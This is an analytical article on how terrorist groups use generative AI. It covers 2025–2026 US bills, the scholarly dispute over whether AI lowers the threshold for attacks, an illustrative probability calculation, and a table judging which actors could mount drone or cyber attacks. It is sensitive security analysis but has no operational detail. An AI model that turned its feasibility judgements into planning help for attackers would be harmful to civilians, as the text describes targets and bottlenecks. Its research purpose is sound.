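Congress has considered assessing terrorist use of AI before regulating it. The House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote on 19 November 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee the next day. In June 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a related bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess annually how designated terrorist organisations use AI against Americans. The department would have to publish the assessment and brief Congress within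 30 days, according to Office of Sen. Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

Neither bill had left the Senate committee by September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The Senate bill would not restrict any AI model, require companies to report dangerous users or give police new powers. A yearly list of incidents from the department would add little to the trackers that private groups already keep, but an assessment based on seized devices and company records could help measure uplift. The bill's focus on designated organisations would also exclude many plotters like those already known in the United States, who often acted alone or in small groups that no government has designated.

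## The dispute in 2026 over how far AI lowers the threshold

Specialists agree that terrorists use chatbots, that the chatbots save them time, and that nobody has shown that AI gave a terrorist group an ability it could not have got some other way. They disagree about whether the obstacles AI removes are the ones that were stopping attackers, and about how long the other obstacles will last.

### The case that AI mainly saves time

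In May, CTC Sentinel (2026) published the fullest sceptical argument, an article by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, three security scholars at Coventry University. They use the concept of affordance from psychology, meaning what a tool lets a particular user do. A chatbot's ability to explain advanced chemistry is an impressive feature, but it is almost useless to someone who plans to drive a van into a crowd.

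Glazzard and colleagues examine four uses of AI that worry researchers. They accept that terrorists can produce propaganda and research targets faster and on a larger scale with AI. They find many scenarios but little evidence for radicalisation by chatbot and for new methods of attack. In their view, terrorists since the 19th century have been early adopters of new ways to communicate, such as newspapers, television and social media, but have preferred cheap and familiar weapons. For example, attackers were turning to knives and vehicles at the time presidents and prime ministers were warning about cyberweapons.

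Exaggerating the threat also does harm. Governments can't use the money and attention they spend on AI-enabled terrorism for other protection, and public alarm can lead to more alarm. The three scholars cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, because fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for it. They think AI-assisted cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals may be a far bigger danger than AI-assisted terrorism.

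CSIS reached a similar view in July, calling AI's help with planning "evolutionary rather than transformational". In its brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian stress that an advanced attack also needs trust, coordination and experience, which software does not provide. They quote the Coventry scholars' line about speculative worst-case scenarios, so the two works are not fully independent.

The emphasis on experience has good historical support. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its skilled engineers had been killed. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks.

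### What the sceptics wrote before July

The Coventry article appeared about two months before Antonia Juelich published her study of Boko Haram on 10 July. CSIS published its brief the same day, so it presumably developed its argument without her findings. Some of the sceptical claims now look weaker than they did then.

Both factions of Boko Haram had set up units to use generative AI. This contradicts a view that CTC Sentinel attributes to the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, that jihadists did not appear to be using it because they had no operational need for it. The CTC Sentinel article also mentions low internet access as a limit, since only 13 percent of people in Chad were online in 2025. That matters less if a unit of five to 20 people can question a chatbot on behalf of a whole faction.

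Glazzard and colleagues also suggested that jihadists might lose legitimacy by relying on AI, though they were writing about propaganda. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI," according to HSToday. In June 2025, the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch called AI a religious duty for every Muslim. Broekaert and Clarke report that it soon withdrew that phrase but kept the rest of its advice on AI.

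Evidence was lacking before July partly because little research had been done. A footnote in the Coventry article mentions a review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which dealt with what terrorists gain from better access to information, and only in passing. The "limited evidence" in May was therefore a weaker reason to doubt that AI lowers the threshold than it would have been if dozens of researchers had looked and found nothing.

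Other sceptical claims still hold. Juelich did not find a new kind of attack, and eighteen ISWAP men died practising a motorcycle jump that AI had helped to plan. Most of her evidence dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than in late 2026.

Google disputes even the more modest findings. It told The New York Times, for *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, that its experts had reviewed the work and found the chatbot's responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". If Google is right, some interviewees overestimated how much AI helped. But Google is defending its own product, and outsiders can't check its assessment without published chat logs.

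Byman's emphasis seems to have shifted. In his December introduction to an article by Juelich, he wrote that terrorists were turning to AI "for far more than propaganda" and that Boko Haram had used it to become more deadly. The interviews support the first claim but can't establish that AI made Boko Haram deadlier.

### Imprecision, distance and nerve

Juelich told HSToday that researchers underestimated terrorists' use of AI "in both scope and character". Her point about character challenges the idea that AI only saves time. A faction that trains specialists, shares what they learn and changes how it organises its raids has gained more than faster access to information. Small Wars Journal summarises this as AI becoming an "organizational capability".

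In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues that three problems with weapons that choose their own targets restrain governments more than terrorists. The weapons are imprecise, they waste money when they fail, and hitting the wrong people has political and moral consequences. An army needs to tell soldiers from civilians, but someone who wants to kill people in a market doesn't, so a cheap, inaccurate weapon may be good enough.

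One counterargument is that an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits has little need for a machine that selects targets, because he can use a gun or a truck. Broekaert and Clarke likewise suspect that Islamic State may find simple drones more efficient than AI-guided ones, although they add that an AI-guided attack might have special propaganda value.

Fishman's answer to this, distance, is a good one. Terrorists have made up for poor technology by getting close to their victims and often by being willing to die. A weapon that works from far away would make that willingness less necessary, so it could weaken one of the main barriers the sceptics cite, the nerve an attack takes. But a piloted drone already provides distance. Autonomy would let an attacker do without a skilled pilot or a working radio link, though they would still have to obtain a weapon, test it and avoid arrest.

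His argument also fits some terrorists much better than others. Kempkey and colleagues note, as does CSIS, that groups that depend on local people for recruits and money have reason to worry about killing the wrong people. Those the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists are the least restrained in this way, since they hate society at large and have no supporters to lose. But they tend to act alone or in small groups, without the workshops and testing grounds that a new weapon requires.

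Fishman expects attacks with AI-enabled weapons within a few years. He says he wrote most of the article in late 2024, so his prediction rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on the evidence that came out in 2026. He also discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

### How fast the barriers might fall

The sceptics describe AI as it was when they wrote. Glazzard and colleagues say that AI "at this time" offers efficiency rather than new abilities, and CSIS calls for regular reappraisals. People who stress the pace of progress think such judgements soon go out of date. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Juelich co-wrote, notes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. It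 also makes nine testable predictions, more than most warnings in this field.

Sceptics can reply that better models don't make terrorists adopt them faster. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption as a cycle that starts with clumsy experiments, moves through refinement to a breakthrough, and ends in a contest with the authorities. In the online discussions they studied, Islamic State supporters proposed ideas more often than they showed results. Groups also differ. In Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* (2026), Sara Harmouch writes that Islamic State wants immediate results from AI, while al-Qaeda is taking a longer view.

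A delay in adopting a technology may not last, though. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. Boko Haram's factions seem to have adopted chatbots faster, going from the first reported training in 2023 to regular use in 2024.

It is harder to say whether better AI will overcome the barriers of trust and practice. Kempkey and colleagues argue that it already solves part of the trust problem, because a chatbot can adapt its answers and help with mistakes without involving another person who might be an informant. As for practice, former fighters told Juelich that AI spared them some dangerous trial and error, though some fighters still died while experimenting.

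AI agents can do more in cyberattacks, where they can do the practising themselves. Less than seven months after the Coventry article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into the hardest network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to test them. The sceptics are still right that nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group, but that is a weaker guide to the next few years than it was in May. For physical attacks, Kempkey and colleagues think agents have advanced least in carrying out the attack.

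### A calculation with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why both sides can sound right. Suppose an attack has five steps: getting money and materials, learning the skill, practising, keeping the plan secret and carrying it out. Suppose also that each step has a 50 percent chance of success, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. These numbers are made up and don't describe any real kind of attack.

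If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance for one step to 90 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If it does so for three steps, the overall chance is about 18 percent.

| Steps that AI raises to 90 percent | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attacks from 100 attempts | Expected attacks from 200 attempts |
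|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 3 percent | 3 | 6 |
| One | About 6 percent | 6 | 11 |
| Three | About 18 percent | 18 | 36 |

In this example, even perfect help with one step could only double the chance of success, which is the sceptics' point. Help with three steps makes success nearly six times as likely, which is why others worry about gains that look small one at a time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many steps AI improves.

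Doubling the number of attempts also doubles the expected number of attacks, even if nobody becomes more skilled. Twice as many attempts, together with help on three steps, would raise the expected number from 3 to 36. Kempkey and colleagues use the same logic for catastrophic terrorism, estimating expected harm as attempts × success rate × severity. They think AI-assisted planning could realistically raise the number of attempts and the success rate in the near term but is unlikely to raise severity yet. They rate only the direction of each change, not its size.

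Attempts can also rise sharply without AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in late November 2022.

### Where the calculation misleads

The steps in a real plot aren't independent, because a plotter's care and skill affect all five. Suppose half of 100 plotters have an 80 percent chance at each step and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The average chance at each step is still 50 percent, but about 16 of the 100 would succeed instead of three, nearly all from the capable half.

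If AI raised everybody's chance of passing one step to 90 percent, the expected number of attacks would rise from about 16 to between 18 and 19. That is an increase of about 13 percent, compared with 80 percent in the version that assumes independence. The capable plotters would probably have passed that step anyway, and most of the others would still fail at another step. Assuming independence can therefore make the starting risk look too low and AI's effect look too large.

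That result could reverse if one step is much harder than the others. If four steps each have a 90 percent chance of success and the fifth has only 5 percent, about 3 percent of attempts succeed, much as in the first example. Raising the hard step to 50 percent would raise the total to about 33 percent, so help with that step alone would make success ten times as likely. If former ISWAP members are right that AI supplied the last answers they needed to arm drones, their group may have been held back by a hard step like this.

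Help with one step can also make another less likely to succeed. If a chatbot raised the chance of completing the skill step from 50 to 90 percent, but the records it left lowered the chance of staying secret from 50 to 30 percent, the overall chance would barely change, staying at about 3 percent.

New plotters may also be less capable than existing ones. If AI encouraged another 100 people to try and each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, they would add one attack on average rather than three. Experts cited by Semafor call AI and drones a "force multiplier", and a multiplier adds little for someone who starts with almost no capability.

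### Who could carry out which attack

The table gives rough judgements about attacks on civilians over the next two years. "Already done" means an actor of this kind has carried out such an attack, with or without AI. "Plausible" means such actors have the means or could get them. "Unlikely" means they probably lack something AI won't supply in time, or have little reason to try.

| Attacker | Piloted drone | Autonomous drone | Several drones at once | Data theft or extortion | Physical disruption by cyberattack |
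|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Plausible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Already done | Unlikely without inside knowledge |
| Small cell | Plausible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Group holding territory | Already done | Plausible | Already done | Plausible | Unlikely |
| State-backed group | Already done | Plausible | Already done | Plausible | Already done on a small scale |
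| Criminal gang | Already done | Unlikely | Plausible | Already done | Unlikely on purpose |

Lone actors and small cells can buy a piloted drone and learn to fly it, and a chatbot might help them prepare. Explosives have been the harder part in several known plots. A cell has more people to do the work than a lone actor, but also more who might talk, so it isn't clearly more likely to succeed. Insurgents, state-backed groups and cartels have already killed people with piloted drones and don't need AI to continue.

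A state-backed group is the most likely of the five to use an autonomous drone first, because a sponsor could give it a finished system. But CSIS notes that sponsors generally prefer attacks they can deny and control, and that a group with advanced AI might develop abilities its sponsor didn't want it to have. A group that holds territory would have to buy, capture or build its own system, but it has room to test one. Broekaert and Clarke cite analysts who suspect that JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, already uses AI models to help modify its drones, but they say this needs more evidence.

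Lone actors and small cells lack the space, time and spare aircraft for testing. A ready-made system they could buy cheaply would change this judgement more than a better chatbot would. Gangs have the money, but they usually want to hit a particular rival, official or village, and they already have pilots.

Hamas and resistance groups in Myanmar have attacked with many drones at once, which took many operators and long preparation. A cartel has enough people and money to do the same. A cell would need several pilots and more explosives, and each new recruit or purchase would give the police another chance to discover the plan.

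AI could eventually replace some of those pilots. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let groups of drones coordinate an attack after one operator picked the target, according to Kempkey and colleagues. They found no operational use of a swarm that chose its own targets. They also judge that armed groups have so far acquired human skill, rather than AI, from wars, and skilled people are hard for a lone actor to recruit.

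AI has changed data theft and extortion more than any other kind of attack. In 2026 one activist used Claude to help break into at least 14 targets, and criminals run such operations for profit. Small cells, insurgents and state-backed groups could do what the activist did. Boko Haram's factions reportedly used AI for fighting and not for hacking, perhaps because they see more value in a successful raid than in a stolen database.

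To cause physical disruption with a cyberattack, an attacker needs to understand the particular plant, and AI agents have shown that ability mainly in simulations. Vitek Boden, acting alone, spilled sewage in Australia in 2000, but he had worked on the system. Small, poorly protected utilities are the main exception for outsiders. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which allegedly has state backing, apparently tampered with a small Texas water system in 2024. A less skilled group with a good AI agent might manage something similar.

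Ransomware gangs could buy the expertise for a larger attack, but they make money by locking files and would gain little from wrecking a pump. They are more likely to cause physical disruption by accident, as DarkSide did when its attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its own pipeline.
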